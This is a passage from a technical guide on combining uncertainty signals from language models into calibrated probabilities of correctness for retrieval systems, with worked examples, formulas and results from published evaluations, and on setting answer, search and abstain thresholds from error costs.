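The experiments matched the theory, but their design almost guaranteed this. Qwen3 4B had to return a particular word from a short prompt, and a program simulated the judges by flipping the correct verdict with a probability of 0.25, independently for each of up to 17 votes. The results confirm the arithmetic of independent errors but do not show that real judges' errors are independent.

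Rautenberg and Schippkus argue that a fresh context window makes each call independent, which may well be true for a single claim. The bound then requires the judge to be right more than half the time on that claim. If it is not, extra votes reinforce the mistake, as repeated samples can.

Suppose a judge accepts 25% of wrong claims on average, but there are two groups of these claims. It accepts those in the first group, one-fifth of the total, every time, and each of those in the second 6.25% of the time. Seventeen votes would remove nearly all the errors in the second group but none in the first, so the error rate would fall only to 20%, not to the predicted 1.2%.

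Judge models seem to make many of the same errors. GauntletScore combines three models from different companies, and Hobbs and Hinson compared it with each of them on 2,992 claims. Alone, the models had balanced accuracies of 78.7%, 77.8% and 79.6%. If their errors were independent, a simple majority vote would reach about 88%. GauntletScore reached 80.0%, and its 0.37-point lead over the best single model was not statistically significant. GauntletScore does not use a simple majority vote, and wrong labels in the test make all the judges appear to err together, but neither seems likely to explain the eight-point gap.

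Agreement between different judges can still identify the easy cases. On the full test, two of GauntletScore's models both classified 5,911 claims with high confidence as supported. These were about a fifth of all the claims, and the classification was correct for 98.7% of them. The system accepted them without running its third and most expensive model.

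## Combining the signals into one probability of correctness

The Harrow Vale system now has four numbers for its wrong answer of 1911. Raw confidence is 0.82, agreement among the ten samples is 0.60, P(True) is 0.70, and the support score against the town history is 0.05. The support score suggests the answer is wrong, while the other three suggest it is right. The system needs to combine them into a single calibrated probability that the answer is right, because none of them is that probability on its own.

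Developers can multiply the signals together, use support scores to correct an uncertainty measure, or train a small model to weigh everything at once.

### Multiplying confidence by agreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply a score from the token probabilities by a score from repeated sampling. The simplest version to read comes from CVS Health's *Consistency and Confidence (CoCoA)*, which documents a function in a software library. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens and $m$ other samples $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

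$$\text{CoCoA}(y) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L} \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(y, y_i)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two answers, from 0 to 1. Using the library answer's 0.82 and its agreement of 0.6, the product is 0.49, so the wrong date drops below one half.

The real function would give a score of 0.54, because it normalises for length, which raises the plain product of the two token probabilities from 0.82 to 0.91. The choice of similarity measure affects the score much more. CVS Health compares embeddings, and those of "1911" and "1921" are very close. If two different years had a similarity of 0.95, the average similarity would be 0.98 and the wrong answer would score 0.89. Exact matching or an entailment model is safer for dates and names.

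Vashurin and colleagues' own formula multiplies uncertainties:

$$U(y) = \big(1 - P(y \mid x)\big) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(1 - s(y, y_i)\big)$$

They derive it from a decision rule that scores an answer by its expected loss, where the loss is how much the answer differs from others the model might have given. Multiplying that loss by the model's own uncertainty gives the formula. (They also use $-\ln P$ in place of $1 - P$.)

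The two versions look equivalent but can rank answers differently, as these invented figures show.

| Answer | Probability | Similarity to other samples | CVS Health's confidence | Original uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

CVS Health's version ranks B above A because one low score is enough to pull confidence down, while the original ranks A above B because one reassuring score is enough to keep uncertainty low. CVS Health's version seems better for a model that often gives wrong answers a probability near 1, but the results published for the original may not apply to it.

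Vashurin and colleagues tested the original on question answering, translation and summarisation. They rejected up to half of the outputs, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the quality of the rest improved. On their scale, random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. The table gives averages over four question sets.

| Uncertainty measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
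|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| Answer probability | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Difference from other samples | 0.437 | 0.471 | 0.494 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.503 | 0.492 |

CoCoA beat both of its components for every model. In question answering, it beat the better component by only 0.01 to 0.03, but the gain was larger in translation, where Llama's score rose from 0.421 with the better component to 0.519 with CoCoA. Multiplying the two components worked better than adding them. CoCoA Light replaces the extra samples with a small network that predicts the disagreement from the model's internal state. Training the network requires sampled answers but no labels, and once it is trained, the method needs only one answer per question.

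These were all base models, whose token probabilities tend to be better calibrated than those of assistants. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tried CoCoA on a small post-trained model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Question set | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, CoCoA | ECE, answer probability | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
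| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues call CoCoA the most reliable method overall, which holds for calibration but not for AUROC, where its average was slightly below that of the answer probability alone. The drop on GSM8K may come from the similarity measure, since Vashurin and colleagues warn that general-purpose measures can miss small errors in precise reasoning. The ECE figures also depend on rescaling: Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the scores using the range of values in each test set, so the same answer could get a different confidence in a different batch of questions.

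Multiplication also cannot expose a mistake that the model repeats. If all ten samples had said 1911, the product would have stayed at 0.82.

### Correcting uncertainty with support scores

A support score brings in evidence from outside the model. Soudani and colleagues used one to build a correction from their five conditions for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a document. The system answers the question once without documents, giving $r_1$, and once with them, giving $r_2$. It then adjusts the uncertainty $U$ measured with the documents present:

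$$U_{\text{corrected}} = \big(k_4 - k_1 E(r_1, r_2) - k_2 R(r_1) - k_3 R(r_2)\big) \times U$$

Here $E$ is the agreement between the two answers, and $R$ scores how well the documents support each answer. Soudani and colleagues set the four constants by trying many combinations on 300 questions per dataset, looking for a high AUROC and behaviour that met the conditions. With MiniCheck as the support scorer, the best constants on all three datasets were $k_1 = 0.05$, $k_2 = 0.05$, $k_3 = 0.90$ and $k_4 = 1.20$.

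Suppose the uncertainty is 0.50 when the model has the town history.

| Answer without the town history | Answer with it | $E$ | $R(r_1)$ | $R(r_2)$ | Multiplier | Corrected uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 1911 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 1911 | 1921 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 1921 | 1921 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The model's uncertainty rises slightly if it keeps the unsupported 1911 and falls by about two-thirds if it switches to the supported 1921. This example only illustrates the mechanism. Uncertainty measures use different scales, so a value of 0.17 can be compared with other values of the same measure but is not a 17% chance of error.

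The multiplier depends almost entirely on support for the final answer, because $k_3$ is 18 times as large as $k_1$ or $k_2$. It ranges from 0.20 to 1.20, so the formula can remove most of the uncertainty from a supported answer but add only a little to an unsupported one.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 2 with documents from an embedding search, before and after correction with MiniCheck.

| Uncertainty measure | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
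|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.649 → 0.699 | 0.682 → 0.719 | 0.616 → 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.638 → 0.725 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.639 → 0.736 | 0.700 → 0.783 | 0.624 → 0.722 |
| Spread around a central point | 0.636 → 0.718 | 0.682 → 0.749 | 0.621 → 0.714 |

With MiniCheck scoring support, the correction improved every measure on every dataset. With an ordinary entailment classifier instead, semantic entropy scored only 0.698 on Natural Questions. Soudani and colleagues also tried scoring support by how much the documents changed the probability of each answer token, but semantic entropy then scored 0.671, slightly worse than with no correction.

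The correction did not fix every fault. On Natural Questions, when Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer with and without documents, semantic entropy rose as it should in 34% of cases before correction and 33% after. When documents led the model from a right answer to a wrong one, semantic entropy rose in 36% of cases before correction and 47% after. The correction may fall short partly because its multiplier can raise uncertainty by at most 20%, which is often too little to offset the drop that comes with adding a document.

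The formula, like the five conditions, assumes that the documents are true. If the model switched its answer to 1912, the date in the old guidebook, that answer would also get a corrected uncertainty of 0.17.

### Allowing for true claims that the sources omit

A claim with no support may still be true if the passages simply do not cover it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, handle this by splitting the probability that a claim $c$ is true into two cases. Let $F$ mean that the passages support the claim:

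$$P(c \text{ true}) = P(F)\,P(c \text{ true} \mid F) + \big(1 - P(F)\big)\,P(c \text{ true} \mid \text{not } F)$$

The FRANQ method uses AlignScore's support score for $P(F)$. In long answers, it estimates the probability that a supported claim is true from the claim's token probabilities when the passages are in the input. For an unsupported claim, it uses the token probabilities from running the same words through the model again without the passages, on the reasoning that such a claim must have come from the model's training.

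Suppose the model answers 1921, with a probability of 0.96 when it has the town history and 0.05 when it does not. FRANQ's score is (0.95 × 0.96) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.91. If the model instead keeps 1911, with a probability of 0.82 either way, the score is (0.05 × 0.82) + (0.95 × 0.82) = 0.82, the same as the raw confidence. The town history contradicts 1911, but the formula treats the claim as if the passages omitted it, and so relies on the model's memory.

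Recalibration reduces this problem. Fadeeva and colleagues fit separate calibration maps for supported and unsupported claims, because claims with the same raw score can be true at different rates in the two groups. If only 40% of unsupported claims with a raw score of 0.82 were true, the score for 1911 would fall to about 0.42. That figure would still average over claims that the passages contradict and claims that they do not mention, so a system that can distinguish the two should use a separate map for each.

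FRANQ detected factual errors more accurately than existing methods in tests on long and short answers. The long-answer tests used only 76 questions, although each model's answers yielded many claims (1,782 for Llama 3B, for example).

### Training a combiner on labelled answers

Fixed formulas use the same weights for every model, but a signal that works well for one model can be useless for another. A trained combiner learns the weights from answers that people or a grading program have marked right or wrong. The simplest common choice is logistic regression. For signals $s_1, \dots, s_K$, it estimates

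$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_K s_K)}}$$

Training chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_k$ that make the observed labels most likely, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose training gave $b = -4.5$ and weights of 1 for raw confidence, 1.5 for agreement and 5 for support. If the model keeps 1911 after reading the town history, with the same raw confidence and agreement as before and a support score of 0.05, the sum is −4.5 + 0.82 + (1.5 × 0.60) + (5 × 0.05) = −2.53, and the estimated probability is 0.07. If it instead answers 1921 with a raw confidence of 0.96, nine of ten samples agree, and the support score is 0.95, the sum is −4.5 + 0.96 + (1.5 × 0.90) + (5 × 0.95) = 2.56, and the estimated probability is 0.93. These weights are invented, but a real combiner would work the same way.

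Chauhan and colleagues ran the broadest test of trained combiners, which they call supervised ensembles. They gave the combiners more than a dozen scores for each short answer, including token probabilities, several measures of agreement among samples, stated confidence and P(True). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual questions, mathematics, reading comprehension, code and claims in long answers.

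The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task. The comparison favoured the single score because the researchers picked it using the test results, which a developer could not do. Ensembles also had the lowest ECE in 29 of the 32 combinations, and the best ensemble's ECE never exceeded 0.06. CVS Health's version of CoCoA was never the best single score.

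The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on two sets of factual questions. "Text only" scores do not need token probabilities, and most of them compare sampled answers.

| Model and questions | Best score from one answer's token probabilities | Best text-only score | Text-only ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.856 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.763 | 0.771 |
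| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SimpleQA | 0.542 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.786 | 0.841 |

On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probabilities were nearly useless, but a score that used only the text of its responses reached 0.845. Most of that improvement came from choosing a different signal, and combining signals added only about 0.02. Combining them added considerably more on HotpotQA.

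Claims in long answers were harder to judge. For GPT-4o's claims about rivers, the best ensemble had an AUROC of 0.713, so it ranked many false claims above true ones.

A few hundred labelled answers are usually enough to train a combiner. The performance of logistic regression usually levelled off after 200 to 300, and sometimes sooner. Random forests, which average many decision trees, needed 300 to 500 but sometimes ended up performing better. Gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors, sometimes got worse on long answers as training data increased. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the default. They also note that training an ensemble takes little extra work, because finding the best single score already requires labelled answers.

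The ensembles performed fairly well on new data of a similar kind. Chauhan and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on a related one, for example training on SimpleQA and testing on HotpotQA. The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of an ensemble trained and tested on the same dataset.

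These transfer results concern ranking, but the probabilities may transfer less well, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was right far more often on HotpotQA than on SimpleQA. The study did not test transfer between models or between subjects, such as from mathematics to factual questions. It also tested models without retrieval, so it does not show how much support scores would add.

### Predicting factual confidence in a retrieval system

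In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) trained a combiner for a system with retrieval. It checks the passages before the model answers, then checks the answer.

The passage check uses questions with known source documents to calculate a retrieval score that about 90% of correct passages should reach, then discards any new passage that scores lower. With Llama 3 8B, this filter raised the share of consistent answers from 53.0% to 59.5% on one set of expert questions, but lowered it on two sets of financial questions, from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%.

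The filter did harm where the search was weak. If the right passage is not among the ten the search returns, no threshold can recover it. The 90% figure also assumes that the correct passages in new searches are like those used to set the threshold. Geissler and colleagues suggest checking how often at least one passage passes the filter, which should happen for roughly 90% of questions. On the two financial sets, it happened for only 76% and 61% of questions.

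After the model answers, a logistic regression predicts from its attention weights whether the answer is consistent with the passages. For each passage $c_i$, the program computes a lookback ratio, which measures how much attention the model paid to that passage while writing:

$$\text{LR}(c_i) = \frac{K \cdot A(c_i)}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{output})}$$

Here $A$ is average attention per token and $K$ is the number of passages. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, the units that calculate attention. The program computes a ratio for each head and averages it over the answer. For Llama 3 8B and ten passages, this gives 10,240 inputs. GPT-3.5 supplied the labels.

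This classifier's AUROC reached 0.77 on new questions from the datasets it was trained on, but was usually around 0.87 on its training data. The gap suggests overfitting, which is unsurprising with so many inputs and fewer than 7,000 examples in each group of datasets. A version that used attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, reached 0.82. Both versions did worse on other datasets, by up to 16%.

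Geissler and colleagues nevertheless recommend the version with the lower score. Adding attention to the instructions and the question improved the results, so the whole-prompt classifier was probably learning partly from the type of question. It might learn, for instance, that answers about finance are often wrong. This pattern is useful while the mix of questions stays the same, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer follows from its passages. Any trained combiner can learn shortcuts like this, so it is worth testing on a different kind of question even if the main results look good.

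### Fitting the recalibration map

A combined score is not yet a probability. A product of 0.49 or a corrected uncertainty of 0.17 needs a recalibration map, and even a logistic regression's output needs checking. Developers can fit the map in four steps:

1. Collect answers from the complete system, including failed searches, and label each one right or wrong.
2. Split the questions into three parts. All claims from one answer should go into the same part, because they often share a source and an error.
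3. Choose the formula or train the combiner on the first part, then fit the map on the second.
4. Measure ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the third part, which should play no role in the earlier choices.

Fitting the map on the same answers used to fit the combiner would make the scores look better than they are, because the combiner was already fitted to their labels.

The table shows an invented example with 400 answers set aside to fit the map. Each answer's score is its raw confidence multiplied by its agreement.

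| Combined score | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Probability after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 28 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy does not fall as the score rises, so it merges the second and third groups. The product of 0.49 for the wrong library date then becomes a probability of 0.33. That estimate comes from 180 answers, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points. If the score measures uncertainty, a higher score gives a lower probability.

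Using separate maps for different groups can change how a score ranks answers, which a single map cannot do. For example, if a supported claim and an unsupported claim both score 0.8, their maps might turn these scores into 0.9 and 0.4, breaking the tie. However, each map then has fewer labels to train on. Fadeeva and colleagues divided 500 labelled training claims between the two groups.

Mistakes in the labels carry over into the map. Fadeeva and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search label their claims. Its "true" labels were right 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels, taken together, were right only about 40% of the time. People then reviewed all the claims labeled false or unverifiable, which raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91% for one model's answers. A map fitted on the original labels would have produced probabilities that were too low,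 because many true claims would have counted as errors.

### Signals that repeat each other

It is tempting to treat each signal as a separate piece of evidence. If signals were independent, a system could multiply their odds. Suppose that half of all answers are right and that each score $c_k$ is a calibrated probability. The combined odds would then be

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \prod_k \frac{c_k}{1 - c_k}$$

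For the wrong date, 1911, raw confidence gives odds of 0.82 / 0.18 = 4.56, P(True) gives 2.33 and agreement gives 1.5. Multiplying these odds gives 15.9, or a probability of 0.94, which is higher than the probability from any of the three signals alone.

Adding the support score of 0.05 lowers the probability only to 0.46, because the calculation counts the model's own judgment three times, which almost cancels out the evidence from the town history. Combining only raw confidence and the support score would have given 0.19.

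The error is that all three signals come from the same model. If its training text linked Harrow Vale with 1911, that one fact raises the token probabilities, makes the samples agree and leads the model to approve its own answer. For $n$ equally reliable signals whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent signals:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

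Three signals with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.15 independent ones.

A trained combiner avoids most of this double counting because it sets all the weights jointly. If two signals always rise and fall together, logistic regression divides the weight between them instead of counting each in full. But it cannot add information that the signals lack. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, ensembles of scores based on a single answer's token probabilities beat the best individual score of that type in only 11 of 20 cases, apparently because the scores were too similar, while text-only ensembles beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20.

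Retrieval can make signals from different sources fail on the same answer. A guidebook with the wrong date can raise the model's confidence, make all ten samples agree and give the false claim a high support score. With the invented weights above, 1912 could easily get the same 0.93 as 1921. Developers should check which signals are high on the same wrong answers, since a low correlation over all answers can hide this. If the labelled set contains no misleading passages, the combiner cannot learn how often they make the signals fail together.

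### Removing one signal at a time

Developers should test each signal alone before combining them, because a plausible signal can fail to predict correctness or even predict the opposite. In *AB-RAG*, Kamthan (2026) added up three signals with fixed weights: the model's certainty, the agreement between the answer and the retrieved evidence, and the variance of the retrieval scores. Only the model's certainty strongly predicted correct answers. Agreement with the evidence was not a useful signal for short answers, perhaps because a similarity measure has little to compare with a passage when the answer is a single name. The variance had the wrong sign, so the original formula raised confidence when it should have lowered it. After Kamthan corrected this, 57.6% of the high-confidence answers on one set of factual questions matched the reference exactly, compared with none of the low-confidence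 ones. Most of that difference probably came from the model's certainty.

The next test is to remove each signal from the full set, retrain the combiner and measure the loss:

$$\Delta_k = \text{AUROC}(\text{all signals}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{all except } k)$$

When measuring how much a signal contributes, retraining the combined model without it matters because the remaining signals may be able to supply some of the same information. Setting the signal to zero without retraining would overstate its value.

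The results in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* show the difference, although the paper's system predicts when a model will need documents, not whether an answer is right.

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities and wording | 0.71 |
| Token probabilities and use of context | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.76 |

Adding wording to the token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.05, but removing it from the full set lowered AUROC by only 0.03. The corresponding figures for use of context were 0.07 and 0.05. The two kinds of signal overlap, so their separate gains add up to slightly more than their combined gain.

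If removing a signal barely lowers performance, the signal may be worthless or another signal may duplicate it. For example, if raw confidence and P(True) carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and a developer might wrongly discard both. Removing overlapping signals together shows what they contribute as a group. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing every score that needs token probabilities lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.851 on SimpleQA and from 0.841 to 0.786 on HotpotQA.

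Developers can then weigh each loss against the computation the signal requires. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation where a service provides them, while measuring agreement may require generating ten extra answers. Developers should also repeat the test on several random splits of the data, because many differences are no larger than the variation between splits.

Removing signals can improve an ensemble. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the full ensemble had an AUROC of 0.822, but the text-only ensemble reached 0.857. The model answered 93% of the 1,000 questions correctly, so each combiner had only about 50 wrong answers to learn from, and the extra scores probably led it to fit noise.

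## Deciding whether to answer, search again, revise or abstain

With the town history and the invented weights above, the system gives 1911 a probability of 0.07 and 1921 a probability of 0.93, so it should revise its answer to 1921. Whether 0.93 is high enough to show the user that date depends on how much harm a wrong date would do.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

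$$p - (1 - p)L$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when $p$ is greater than $t = L/(1+L)$. Turning the formula around gives the penalty that matches a chosen threshold:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. For the date of 1921, the expected score is 0.72 with a penalty of 3 and 0.30 with a penalty of 9. If the town were about to carve the date on a plaque, the penalty for a mistake might be 19 points. The threshold would then be 0.95 and the expected score −0.40, so the system should abstain or look for a second source.

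The rule works only if $p$ is calibrated. The raw confidence of 0.82 in the answer 1911 would pass a threshold of 0.75, but the recalibrated estimate of 0.33 would not.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods after post-training. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, however low the model's confidence. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1. Retrieval does not change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when a search finds nothing.

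"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions can place "I don't know" below a reply that contains factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

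| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. A penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were prompted to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2% for o4-mini.

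Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested four models on SimpleQA, with and without a check for hallucinations. In the check, the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. When the rubric has no penalty, the model picks the better of the two answers instead. Each cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

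| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject it. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. This happened even though the prompt stated the penalty.

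Kalai and colleagues argue that search and larger models will not bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no discoverable answer, such as an unlisted birthday. They concede that ordinary tests are closer to real use, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that follows a stated penalty for wrong answers may still misjudge the stakes when users don't state them.

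The experiment compares scores but doesn't train any model under different scoring rules. It shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but measuring how this affects a model's behaviour would require a training experiment.

### One threshold applied to raw and recalibrated confidence

Chhikara tested what happens when a retrieval system applies the same threshold to raw and recalibrated confidence. The test used matched trajectory replay, which sets the documents and answers in advance. Otherwise, two systems that search at different times would also see different documents and write different answers, making the comparison hard to interpret.

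For each question, the program alternates passages that support the answer with distractors that only look relevant, then divides them into three batches. The model answers and states its confidence with no passages, then after each batch. The program saves all four answers and replays them through two controllers that see different confidence scores. One uses the stated confidence, and the other first passes it through an isotonic recalibration map. Both follow the same rule:

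- If confidence is at least 0.7, give the current answer.
- If it is lower and some batches remain, retrieve the next one.
- If none remain, abstain when confidence is 0.3 or below, and otherwise refer the question elsewhere.

Chhikara fitted one recalibration map per model, using 4,910 questions that the models answered without passages, and tested the controllers on 1,852 other questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue. In the table, each arrow runs from raw to recalibrated confidence. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answered correctly. Referred questions count as unanswered because no one handled them.

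| Model and questions | Selective accuracy | Coverage | Overall accuracy | Average retrievals | Overall accuracy, always retrieving three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100.0% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5% |
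| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3% |

Recalibration raised selective accuracy in all six cases, by 15.8 to 41.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA but fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue, where the system left many more questions unanswered. Because recalibration kept the answers in the same order of confidence, it had the same effect as raising the threshold on the raw scores.

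The fall on MuSiQue looks less bad when wrong answers are penalized. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a penalty of about 2.3 points for each wrong answer. If retrieval carries no penalty, recalibration would change the score per 100 MuSiQue questions from −180 to −6 for Mistral, from −61 to 12 for GPT-OSS and from −84 to −23 for Qwen. All three improved, but only GPT-OSS did better than a system that never answers, which would score 0.

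Always retrieving three times gave the best overall accuracy in all six cases. This policy answered every question, and in five cases its accuracy still roughly matched or beat the recalibrated system's accuracy on just the questions that system chose to answer. On HotpotQA, for example, 83% of Mistral's answers were right under either policy, but the recalibrated system answered only 56% of the questions.

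Part of the problem was the map itself. The table shows ECE before and after recalibration, with both question sets combined.

| Model | No passages | One batch | Two batches | Three batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.442 → 0.025 | 0.274 → 0.181 | 0.273 → 0.167 | 0.154 → 0.230 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.277 → 0.025 | 0.122 → 0.095 | 0.127 → 0.086 | 0.061 → 0.080 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.255 → 0.020 | 0.220 → 0.055 | 0.210 → 0.070 | 0.128 → 0.146 |

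The map worked very well without passages and still helped after one or two batches, but it made calibration worse after three. With three batches, Mistral stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 2,293 of its 2,457 answers. These answers were right 79% of the time, yet the map lowered their average confidence from 0.93 to 0.56. The map had been fitted to answers given without evidence, when Mistral's high confidence meant little, and it applied the same correction after the evidence arrived. Many answers that should have passed the 0.7 threshold therefore failed it. A separate map for each number of retrievals should reduce this error.

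All these results come from prepared passages, whereas a real agent would write new queries based on what it had found.

### What another search is worth

Confidence estimates whether the current answer is right. The value of another search depends on how likely it is to lead to a better decision, which can differ greatly between two questions answered with equal confidence.

Let $V(p)$ be the expected score from the better of answering and abstaining:

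$$V(p) = \max\big(0,\; p - (1-p)L\big)$$

If a search costs $k$ points and leaves the best available answer with probability $p'$ of being right, the search is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[V(p')] - V(p) - k$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the search might find. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model has a confidence of 0.60 in two answers, so it would abstain on both. One question is when the Harrow Vale library opened, and the index has a 50% chance of returning a page that settles the date with a probability of 0.95. That result would be worth 0.80 points, so the search is worth 0.40 minus its cost. The other question is how many people attended the opening, which nobody recorded. A search there has only a cost.

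In Chhikara's tests, another batch of passages turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. Retrieval was useful on average, but these rates don't show which questions another search would help answer. Developers could train a separate predictor on saved runs to estimate whether the next search will correct the answer. Lin and colleagues discuss a similar quantity for agents, the gain from intervening now instead of continuing, and note that researchers have no standard way to estimate it.

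Many systems use a simple threshold instead. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can answer, search, revise or abstain. Llama 3.1 8B answers from memory, and the system scores the claims in its answer. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 70, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the system searches trusted sources on the subject, removes irrelevant documents, has the model write a new answer and scores its claims against the documents. If the score is still too low, the system searches the general web. If that fails too, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

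When another language model compared the pipeline's answers with Llama's unaided answers, the pipeline's win rate was 83.7% on questions about who held a role at a given time and 78.0% on questions about global statistics. But the pipeline often accepted false premises in questions, and Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching. The single threshold is another weakness, because a score of 70 based on memory may not mean the same chance of being right as a score of 70 based on documents.

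### Deleting claims to meet an error rate

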